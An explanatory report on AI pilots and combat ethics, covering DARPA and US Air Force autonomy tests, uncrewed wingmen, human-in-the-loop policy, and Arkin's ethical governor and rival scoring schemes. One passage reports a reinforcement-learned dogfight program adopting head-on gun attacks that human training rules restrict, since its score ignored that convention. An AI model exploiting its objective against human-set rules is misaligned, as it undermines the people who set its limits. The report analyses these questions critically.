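# Whether an AI pilot can make moral decisions in combat, and what it would mean to give it discretion over attack and rescue

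## What an AI pilot is and what combat pilots have to decide

An AI pilot is software that controls an aircraft and chooses its manoeuvres, and possibly its attacks, without moment-to-moment human commands. Unlike a conventional autopilot, which holds a course that a person has set, it works out the course itself. In several of the best-known programmes, the software learned to do this by trial and error in simulation. Software of this kind first flew a real fighter-type jet in December 2022, and in June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed combat aircraft that depend on it. By then, philosophers, lawyers and roboticists had spent about two decades arguing over whether a machine could make a combatant's ethical decisions and whether people should let it.

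Two decisions illustrate that part of the work. In the first, a fighter pilot has a radar contact some sixty kilometres away that is closing fast and does not answer the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It may be a hostile aircraft, a friendly one with broken equipment, or an airliner. Firing may kill comrades or passengers, but waiting may give an enemy time to kill the pilot. Pilots can misidentify aircraft even at close range. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people.

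Most air combat now takes place beyond visual range, where pilots must rely on sensors to tell friend from foe. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) described how Lockheed Martin tested software on an F-35 to help pilots do this. The article also reported a warning that military AI can hallucinate, or produce confident but false output, and that good training data are scarce because unfriendly states hide what their aircraft can do. The software therefore probably has the least training data on the aircraft that pilots most need help recognising.

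The other decision concerns rescue. For example, a two-person crew has ejected over hostile territory, and one of them is talking on a survival radio. A helicopter has tried to reach them once and turned back under fire. Its pilot can try again immediately, while the survivors are still free, or wait for escorts and darkness and risk their capture. Another attempt risks the lives of everyone on the helicopter to save two people. Militaries call this work combat search and rescue, and a recent example is an operation in Iran in April 2026.

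In both cases the pilot has discretion, which is the authority to choose among permitted actions when orders and rules do not determine which one to take. Legal theorists disagree about what discretion is, but it always has limits. For a combat pilot, those limits come from the law of armed conflict and military orders.

### The rules around the choice

The main legal rules on attack appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of the rules below as binding custom.

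Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects an airliner on a pilot's radar screen but not a friendly fighter, which is a military aircraft like any other, so the duty not to shoot down one's own side has to come from orders and training.

The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands beside a block of flats. The launcher is a lawful target, but the pilot (or whoever plans the strike) must still judge whether the likely deaths in the flats are too many for the military advantage of destroying it. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not show whether the attack was lawful.

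Precautions in attack are duties to verify targets, to choose the weapon, timing and approach that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it proves unlawful. The duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun, so when any aircraft acts on a command given some minutes earlier, somebody or something has to keep checking that the reasons for the command still hold.

A person who is hors de combat is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or shipwreck, and may not be attacked unless they resume fighting or try to escape. No one may fire on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress during their descent. Once they land in enemy-held territory, they must have a chance to surrender unless they are plainly engaged in a hostile act. Paratroopers have no such protection during their descent, so whether someone under a parachute is protected depends on why they jumped,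 even though the two can look identical. Surrender by an aircraft in flight is even harder to recognise because there is no generally agreed signal for it.

Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what it forbids. For the doubtful radar contact, they often matter more than the treaty. A commander may require two independent means of identification before a long-range shot, or permission from a controller on another aircraft, and may change either requirement overnight. A pilot who has satisfied every rule may still hold fire, and the rules on attack don't specify how many lives a helicopter pilot should risk on a rescue.

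### What AI pilots have done so far

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other in close-range gun fights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It had learned through reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Among other things, it had learned to point straight at an oncoming opponent and fire in the last moments before the two aircraft passed.

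Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun attacks to prevent collisions. The restriction is a safety measure for practice, so the tactic would not be unlawful in war, and some observers thought the habit of following it simply put the human pilot at a disadvantage. Still, the episode illustrates how software that learns from a score will disregard a human convention that the score leaves out. The simulator also favoured the program by giving it exact data on its opponent's position and speed. The software chose every manoeuvre and every shot, but people had already decided that there would be a fight and that the other aircraft was an enemy. The pilot with the doubtful radar contact does not know whether the other aircraft is an enemy.

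The work then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. AI agents (programs that choose flight actions from sensor data) flew it from December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them fought a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat as the jet pursued a crewed aircraft, manoeuvring at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall told reporters afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight gave little support for that conclusion, because the software chose manoeuvres against an opponent that people had assigned to it, and the aircraft launched no weapons.

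The Air Force and Lockheed Martin used the same jet in Have Remy, a project on evading missiles. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, engineers trained the software in randomised simulations and flew only the best-performing versions. Pilots flew the X-62A to the test area, handed control to the software with a tablet computer, and stood by to take it back while the software evaded simulated missiles. This task has the least moral content of any on this list, because dodging a missile threatens nobody else, at least over an empty range, and a pilot under attack has no time to consult anyone.

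The X-62A is a one-off, but in 2026 the effort spread to ordinary fighters under a programme called Venom, for which the Air Force has adapted six F-16s, according to Dagens PS's *Nu flyger AI amerikanska stridsflygplan*. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an Air Force release, dates the first airworthiness flights to June and the first flights under an agent's control to July. DARPA (2026) explained that the added equipment lets the pilot in the cockpit use a switch to change between human and AI control, so a person decides when the agent may fly and for how long. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of real war.

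Those questions are likely to get harder as the tests proceed. By September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* named combat beyond visual range as the next step. Identification is a large part of the problem at long range, whereas each side in a close dogfight generally knows who the other is.

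### The uncrewed wingmen

Collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs, are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots. The US Air Force wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032, out of an eventual 1,000, and has ordered Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance into production. It buys the AI pilot separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists contracts for the air vehicles and others for what the service calls mission autonomy software.

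On 15 July 2026 an Anduril Fury drone fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Accounts differ on how much the onboard software did. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* credited it with seeking out the target, locking on and computing an intercept, while a human on the ground only gave the order to fire. 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) quotes Anduril's vice-president Mark Shushnar, who said that the software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. Anduril's version is more credible, because the company had every reason to claim more and because there was no physical aircraft to find. The target existed only as data, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première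 fois* (2026). An Australian MQ-28 had destroyed a real target drone with the same type of missile in December 2025, and a Turkish Kizilelma had made a comparable firing the month before.

The Air Force used the July test to state its policy that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the parameters limit the aircraft to one target at one moment, but they would conflict if a pilot could approve, say, any fast jet inside a given block of sky for the next ten minutes. An aircraft that then chose its own targets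 within that block would fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation. The release does not specify how wide the parameters may be.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgement and a senior review of certain systems, but it contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The commitment to have a human decide when CCAs release weapons is a policy of the programme that later leaders could change, although some coverage presents it as a fixed American rule.

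In the autumn the tests moved from single shots to tactics. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in October an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level directives, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot kept the broader tactical decisions, but the Air Force had not disclosed which manoeuvres or tasks the software performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, which *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described as a first. The claim comes from Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flew the aircraft. The company's statement did not say how many aircraft took part or which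 models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

A US Navy test of the same software in December 2025 is better documented. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes two uncrewed jets that flew over a Californian sea range while connected to a simulation. A virtual F/A-18 acted as mission lead and assigned them patrol areas to defend. The software chose how the jets responded when two simulated intruders moved in, but the intruders were already designated as adversaries in the scenario.

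The Vengeance fired its first missile in November 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Airforce Technology) reported that both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. None of these accounts mentions software deciding whether a contact was friend or foe, recognising a surrender, or turning back for a downed crew. The public record therefore provides good evidence about how the aircraft fly and follow commands, but almost none about either of the decisions at the start.

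### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of such aircraft often distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each attack, and a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* gives an example of the second arrangement. In a November 2025 demonstration, an F-22 pilot sent mission commands to a drone from a cockpit interface and could step in, but did not approve its every action.

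People use the phrases loosely. DARPA called the Venom flights "human-on-the-loop", while *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) applied "human-in-the-loop" to the same cockpit and switch. Specifying which task the phrase refers to removes much of the confusion. A person can be on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing during the same sortie, which is the arrangement the Air Force describes for CCAs.

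Approval also varies in quality. An operator is in the loop whether they have studied the sensor picture for a minute or have two seconds to accept a recommendation. Semafor's article on the F-35 test suggested that AI's faster reactions may one day make it untenable to keep a person in the loop.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

*The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), by the philosopher James Moor, classifies machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. This widely used classification helps clarify what it would mean for the software in these aircraft to be ethical.

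An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences, whether or not its designers intended them. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced trafficked boys in Qatari camel races. An uncrewed wingman that flies the most dangerous part of a mission is also an ethical impact agent, because it spares a pilot the risk. A wingman that hit the wrong building would be one too, because of the harm it caused.

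An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built in the right behaviour, although it has no representation of right and wrong. One example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness, although it has no representation of the value of a life.

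Explicit ethical agents represent moral categories such as "civilian" or "excessive harm" and reason from them to a decision. Ideally, they can also show the reasons for it. The closest proposal in the military literature is the ethical governor, a software module that would check each use of force against coded rules and block any that violates them.

For Moor, a full ethical agent makes moral judgements, can justify them, and has the features we normally think this requires, namely consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. An ordinary human pilot qualifies. Moor did not rule out that a machine might one day qualify, but he thought explicit ethical agents were a more sensible goal for research.

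On this scale, everything AI pilots have publicly done falls under the ethical impact and implicit categories. An agent with a minimum separation distance written into its software would be an implicit ethical agent with respect to collisions, but it would still not evaluate whether shooting at the other aircraft is right.

### Three separate questions

Moor's scale describes what a machine is like. It doesn't cover how often the machine would be right or what people should permit it to do. Arguments about AI pilots often confuse these three questions, so it helps to keep them separate.

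A machine reaches the right verdict if it makes the decision that a well-informed and conscientious person would endorse about whether to fire or hold, or whether to go back or wait. Whether a machine can do this is partly an empirical question. In principle, researchers could test it by giving software and pilots the same cases and comparing their errors, but people would first have to agree on the correct answers.

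A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. This is different from reaching correct verdicts. A radar set could flag every airliner correctly for thirty years without being a moral agent. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 were moral agents even though they reached a terrible verdict.

Rightful authority concerns who should have the choice, and an answer to either of the other questions does not by itself settle it. A junior officer may judge a target correctly and be fully responsible for their actions, yet have no authority to order the strike. Conversely, navies have for decades let the Phalanx gun, an automatic last defence for warships, fire on incoming missiles without a separate human command for each one. Nobody thinks the gun is a moral agent, but navies allow this because the threat is narrow and the ship would often be sunk otherwise.

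The US Air Force's position is to reserve authority over weapons to a human operator. This does not commit it to a view on whether software could judge well or be a moral agent. The position also does not cover rescue, where the software might choose to risk an aircraft, or the people in it, without firing at anyone.

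## The case that software could decide better than a person under fire

The best-known argument that a machine could make a combatant's decisions better than a person comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2006 he proposed a project on the subject to the US Army, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He presented his design in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and summarized the reasoning behind it in an article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*.

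Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots to fight them. He argues that people in combat have always broken the laws of war, that training has not stopped them, and that many of the causes lie in human psychology. Soldiers are afraid, angry about dead comrades, and worn down by long exposure to fighting. A machine need not have these weaknesses. If engineers can also give it reliable perception and a usable version of the rules, it should break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and fewer civilians will die. Arkin asks only that the machine do better than the people it would replace, not that it be perfect.

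He gives six reasons to expect an advantage. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can carry sensors that outdo human senses, such as radar that penetrates walls, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Its designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement. Working alongside soldiers, it could also record abuses, and its presence alone might deter some of them.

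The remaining reason is "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a fighter was attacking them. The example supports Arkin's argument because the ship's combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew misread the altitude and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

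His list of the causes of war crimes, drawn from military lawyers and historians, gives the argument less support. Some causes come from the individual soldier, such as the wish for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. Others come from the army or the war, including unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count, and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. Software would remove only the causes that come from the soldier. For example, commanders who want a high body count would set an AI pilot to pursue one.

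Arkin's figures on pilots concern a different failing. Half of the F-86 pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns, and in the Second World War fewer than 1 per cent of fighter pilots accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the enemy aircraft shot down. Arkin treats this as further proof that people make poor combatants. Skill and opportunity may explain some of this, but to the extent that pilots were reluctant to kill, software would remove that restraint along with the anger.

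Arkin later restated his position in stronger words but with tighter limits in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. But he expects machines to surpass people "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-defined situations where they work as adjuncts to human forces. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, but considers calls for an outright ban premature. He also says that these systems are not moral agents and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. His claim is therefore about whether machines can reach the right decision. If they came to obey the law more reliably than soldiers, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them.

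### The survey behind the argument

Arkin's main statistical evidence is MHAT IV, a report on US troops in Iraq by the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and its report was the first in the series to cover battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

About 10 per cent of respondents said that they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. Well over a third thought that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to obtain important information, and 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin also reports these figures:

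| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for unnecessary damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

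The survey also links misconduct to stress, which matters more for Arkin's argument than the overall rates do. Troops with high levels of anger or combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported a similar difference between soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems and those who did not.

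The Army read the results more favourably. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official says that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and credits leadership and training. That claim is too strong, since about one respondent in ten admitted to mistreating someone or damaging property. But attitudes were clearly worse than reported conduct, so counting hostile opinions would exaggerate how often soldiers break the law.

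The published percentages also vary by source. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) covers only the 1,320 soldiers, and reports that 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent had hit or kicked a non-combatant. It also reports that 44 per cent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent. By either figure, at least a large minority would not commit to reporting a possible war crime.

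The survey is weak evidence about pilots for a more basic reason. Its questions on conduct concern insults, blows and broken property, none of which a pilot can inflict from a cockpit. It did not measure how often troops misidentified a target or misjudged the civilian harm from a strike. The setting is also a poor match, because these troops were fighting an insurgency among civilians, and Arkin himself expects ethical robots to be useful in wars between states well before they could cope with that kind of conflict.

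### Three American jets over Kuwait

A closer test of the argument would involve a frightened person who is unsure whether an aircraft is hostile. On 2 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters in Kuwait. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them. All six crew members ejected and survived.

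The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had recently got through their defences and killed six American troops at a port, and more drones and missiles were arriving. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), which draws on the same Wall Street Journal report, Kuwaiti forces declared the American jets hostile when they appeared on radar.

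Officials have confirmed less than this. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reported that Joint Chiefs chairman General Dan Caine had ruled out hostile fire and that Kuwait had opened its own investigation, but that the circumstances remained unclear. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported Congressional Research Service figures that also list the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire.

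From press accounts, the incident looks much like scenario fulfilment. People who had just suffered a deadly attack expected another, and they mistook three approaching aircraft for the enemy. A former US Air Force pilot called it "perplexing" because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such mistakes.

But if Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile as soon as they appeared on radar, the mistake may have come before the pilot made any decision. The accounts do not establish who applied the label, what part software played in it, or whether the coded radio replies failed. An AI pilot that received three tracks marked hostile, along with permission to engage, would probably have fired three missiles too, even without fear. Arkin's argument therefore applies here only if software also identified the jets, and did it better than the Kuwaiti people and equipment did that morning.

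### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the ethical governor based on this argument. It is named after the mechanical governor that kept a steam engine's speed within safe limits. A separate part of the robot's software, the behavioural controller, proposes an action. The governor, which does not look for targets itself, checks the proposal before it reaches the weapons.

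The governor first receives data from the robot's sensors, details of the target and the proposed attack, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence. It converts these into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission permits attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this again each time the controller proposes an action, so a change in the scene can change the result.

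One of the statements is that the target has been "discriminated", meaning identified with enough certainty. In the design, the perception system assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty, λ. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

The governor then retrieves its rules. It keeps the laws of war in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the current mission's rules of engagement in a short-term store. Some rules prohibit actions, such as attacking hospitals, and others require them, such as engaging enemy convoys.

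The governor in Arkin's robot allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. The attack must therefore be lawful and of a kind that someone has ordered. This means the robot never has the option, which human pilots often have, of firing when it isn't required to.

An attack that gets this far goes to a component called the collateral damage estimator. It starts with the most effective weapon and checks each release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards any position that would breach a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the damage to buildings and the number of people the weapon would kill or injure, then keeps the position with the lowest total.

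The estimator compares that total with a limit based on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5 for military necessity. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. If the least harmful option exceeds the limit, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon meets the limit, the attack fails the test.

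In compact form, the governor lets the robot fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies, and H ≤ L(n)

where H is the lowest expected harm that the search can find and L(n) is the limit for a target of necessity n. If any condition fails, a final component turns the proposed attack into a non-lethal action. The governor also tells the operator and the planning software which rule caused the block, so that they can try something else.

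Arkin's laboratory tested the search in a simulation. An uncrewed aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor calculates a release position for a 500-pound bomb that damages neither building, although the blast may kill anyone in the taxi. It permits the attack because the target's assigned importance allows limited civilian harm. The software works out where to release the bomb, but people have already made the moral judgement by filling in the table that sets how much harm is allowed for each level of target importance. The prototype's table values and weapon data were hypothetical.

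### The funeral in the cemetery

In the laboratory's other published scenario, the aircraft is hunting enemy forces when it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a designated kill zone. The target's military necessity is 2. The behavioural controller proposes an attack, as its designers set it to do for every identified enemy in these demonstrations.

The governor's evidence includes four statements: the target is in the kill zone, it has been identified, it is a gathering of troops, and it is near a cultural landmark. The last triggers a coded prohibition on attacks near cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. The simulated decision matches one that US forces made without a governor in Afghanistan in 2006, when a drone filmed a large group of suspected Taliban at a funeral and the Americans held fire under their rules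 of engagement.

The governor reached this seemingly humane verdict because of where the soldiers were, not because they were holding a funeral. If they had buried the same comrade in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and the governor would have gone on to look for a weapon to use. The coded rule is also broader than the law, which protects cultural property from attack but does not give immunity to every soldier near it. Whether better rules could fix these problems is part of the wider dispute over whether combat judgement can be codified.

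The outcome in this scenario depends on the four statements being true. If the map leaves out the cemetery, the governor receives no statement about a landmark and has no reason to block the attack. If the people at the graveside are villagers carrying rifles, as mourners do in some places, and the perception system labels them enemy troops, the governor will protect them only because they are standing in a cemetery. In a kill zone with no landmark nearby, it would approve an attack on them as fully compliant. The design documents call accurate identification a major assumption, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" that remain. In a later essay, he adds the difficulty of recognising people who are hors de combat.

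The same weakness would have mattered over Kuwait. A governor is good at catching an order that looks lawful but breaks a known rule, as long as the scene has been described correctly, but it cannot detect a false description. If a governor on the Kuwaiti jet had received three tracks identified as hostile with high certainty, it would have found no prohibition against shooting down enemy aircraft, and probably an obligation to do so. It could have stopped the missiles only if the tracks had been given the low certainty they warranted.

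The threshold τ lets commanders trade one kind of mistake for another. With the doubtful radar contact from the start of this report, a high threshold protects an airliner or a friendly fighter but gives a real enemy more time to shoot. RSIS's *AI* (2019), a commentary by the military analyst Richard Bitzinger, warned that a machine with zero tolerance for error might become "too ethical" and never attack. In Arkin's design, such a machine would have a threshold that no sensor reading could meet. Choosing a usable threshold means deciding how many mistaken attacks to accept in order to avoid a given number of missed threats, and better software would not settle that question.

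### Weights that commanders set

Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has more recently proposed having software weigh the considerations against each other. In 2014 he chaired a policy commission on drones that included retired senior air force officers, ethicists and engineers. It concluded that nobody could programme lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, because the software could not manage distinction or proportionality.

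In June 2026 Omand told an audience at the Cheltenham Science Festival that he had changed his mind. He now thinks it should be possible to train an AI system to act ethically, and that this is easier in some settings, such as at sea, than in a crowded city. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, Engelsberg Ideas' adaptation of the talk, gives his main reason for the change as the arrival of generative AI and of AI agents that can carry out complex tasks.

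Omand begins with the questions that a person approving an attack has to answer, including whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it would harm, whether a less harmful way exists, and whether there is time to wait. He describes these as "weighted trade-offs between competing values". Commanders would set the weights in advance. The system would use them to find the best option and would log them so that others could later inspect and challenge them. He adds that this would make it easier to hold someone accountable.

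He says that machines would not be moral agents. On Moor's scale, the system he describes would be at most an explicit ethical agent. Like Arkin, he does not expect perfection but thinks there would probably be fewer errors.

Technical progress explains part of this change of mind. In 2014 software could do little with a scene that its programmers had not anticipated, while current systems can describe unfamiliar images and reason about them in words. However, the essay reports no test in which such a system made targeting decisions, and no comparison with human error rates. It does give a reason to run such a test, which the 2014 commission would have thought pointless. Omand also argues from necessity, saying that Russia and China are already fielding such weapons and that some attacks leave only seconds to respond. Those may be reasons to want an ethical machine, but they don't affect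 whether anyone can build one.

Omand has sat on the board of Babcock International, a British defence contractor. His Engelsberg Ideas author note lists his post at King's College London and his government career, but no commercial or advisory roles. His argument does not depend on the board role, but readers may want to know about it because he recommends a class of weapon.

Omand does not give a formula, so this invented example uses the simplest one, a weighted sum. An AI pilot finds an enemy missile launcher beside a block of flats. The software scores four factors from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight set by a commander, and adds the results. It attacks if the total is above zero.

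| Factor | Score | Commander A's weight | Commander B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military effect of the strike | 0.8 | +4 | +4 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.7 | +2 | +1 |
| Expected civilian harm | 0.5 | −5 | −6 |
| Doubt about the identification | 0.3 | −4 | −5 |
| **Total** | | **+0.9** | **−0.6** |

The aircraft attacks under Commander A's weights and holds fire under Commander B's. The commanders agree on the facts and on the value of destroying the launcher. They differ by one point on each of the other weights, and neither set looks unreasonable. A reviewer could not tell from the log which commander was right, but could see exactly where they disagree, which is a real improvement over two pilots each saying that they used their judgement.

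Small factual errors can also reverse the result. If the software had estimated civilian harm at 0.7 instead of 0.5, Commander A's total would have fallen to −0.1 and the aircraft would have held fire. An estimate of how many people are at home in a block of flats could easily be wrong by that much.

A worse problem with a weighted sum is that a good score on one factor can offset a bad score on another. Suppose the strike would have the greatest possible military effect and cannot wait, so both of those factors score 1. Expected civilian harm is only 0.1, but doubt about the identification is 0.9, so the identification is little better than a guess. Commander A's total is then +1.9, which is higher than before, and the aircraft attacks. Under the law, verifying the target is a duty in its own right, and a pilot may not guess, however important the possible target is. Arkin's governor avoids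 this problem because its prohibitions and its certainty threshold are fixed conditions that no military advantage can outweigh. Omand's system would need similar limits, and it would then also depend, as the governor does, on somebody having written the right rules.

### A scoring model for AI fighter pilots

At least one research group has published a numerical model of this kind for combat aircraft. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI*, a conference paper reprinted by *In Compliance Magazine* in 2025, comes from a project that the South Korean government funded. The model gives one score for compliance with national AI principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China, and another for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The legal score covers military necessity, proportionality, distinction, unnecessary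 suffering and honour.

The model multiplies each score by a coefficient for the tactical situation, which depends on situational awareness, time pressure, survivability and compatibility with allies. Another weight, δ, sets the balance between national principles and law in the final result. The researchers ran the model on 38 situations that a combat pilot might face, from a dogfight to a medical evacuation under fire. They used 100 combinations of parameters, seven values of δ and 1,000 sets of battlefield conditions drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

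They then grouped the situations by patterns in the scores, including how much the scores varied. They judged situations with stable scores, such as a limited airstrike in an area where civilians live, suitable for autonomous decisions with minimal human involvement. They called for mandatory human intervention in situations where the scores varied widely, such as an approach to an unidentified object in restricted airspace or a medical evacuation under enemy fire.

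Using these groups to decide what an AI pilot may do alone would be a mistake, because a stable score can still be wrong. A formula that gave every airstrike the same high mark would be perfectly stable. The researchers measured only how much the model's output changes when its inputs change. They used random numbers as inputs, so the model never scored an actual airstrike, with a real building and an estimate of who was inside. They also did not compare its scores with the judgements of pilots or military lawyers.

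The groupings also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. The researchers say the legal score was consistent for a pre-emptive strike on an enemy command centre, yet they list the strike among the unstable situations. They put escorting a civilian aircraft under threat in the stable group, although its legal score was among the most variable. Four of the 38 situations are missing from the groups, including the response to a friendly-fire incident and the recognition of an enemy's gesture of surrender.

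Another problem is that the model multiplies the legal score by a tactical coefficient. Situational awareness matters in law because a pilot has to verify the target. But survivability and compatibility with allies have no bearing on whether the people in a building are civilians, and in this model a change in either would alter the legal score of the same strike. Arkin's prototype is about sixteen years older and much cruder, but it keeps the question of whether an attack is forbidden separate from how useful the attack would be.

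### Which person the software has to beat

Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, so the strength of his argument depends on which soldiers he chooses. He mostly chooses soldiers under severe stress. The evidence confirms that such soldiers behave worse than others, but it also shows that their behaviour can improve without robots.

After a further survey in 2007 found no improvement, the American general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a new training programme. Leaders at each level taught the people directly under them, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers in one brigade anonymously, 397 before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating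 a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking people fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

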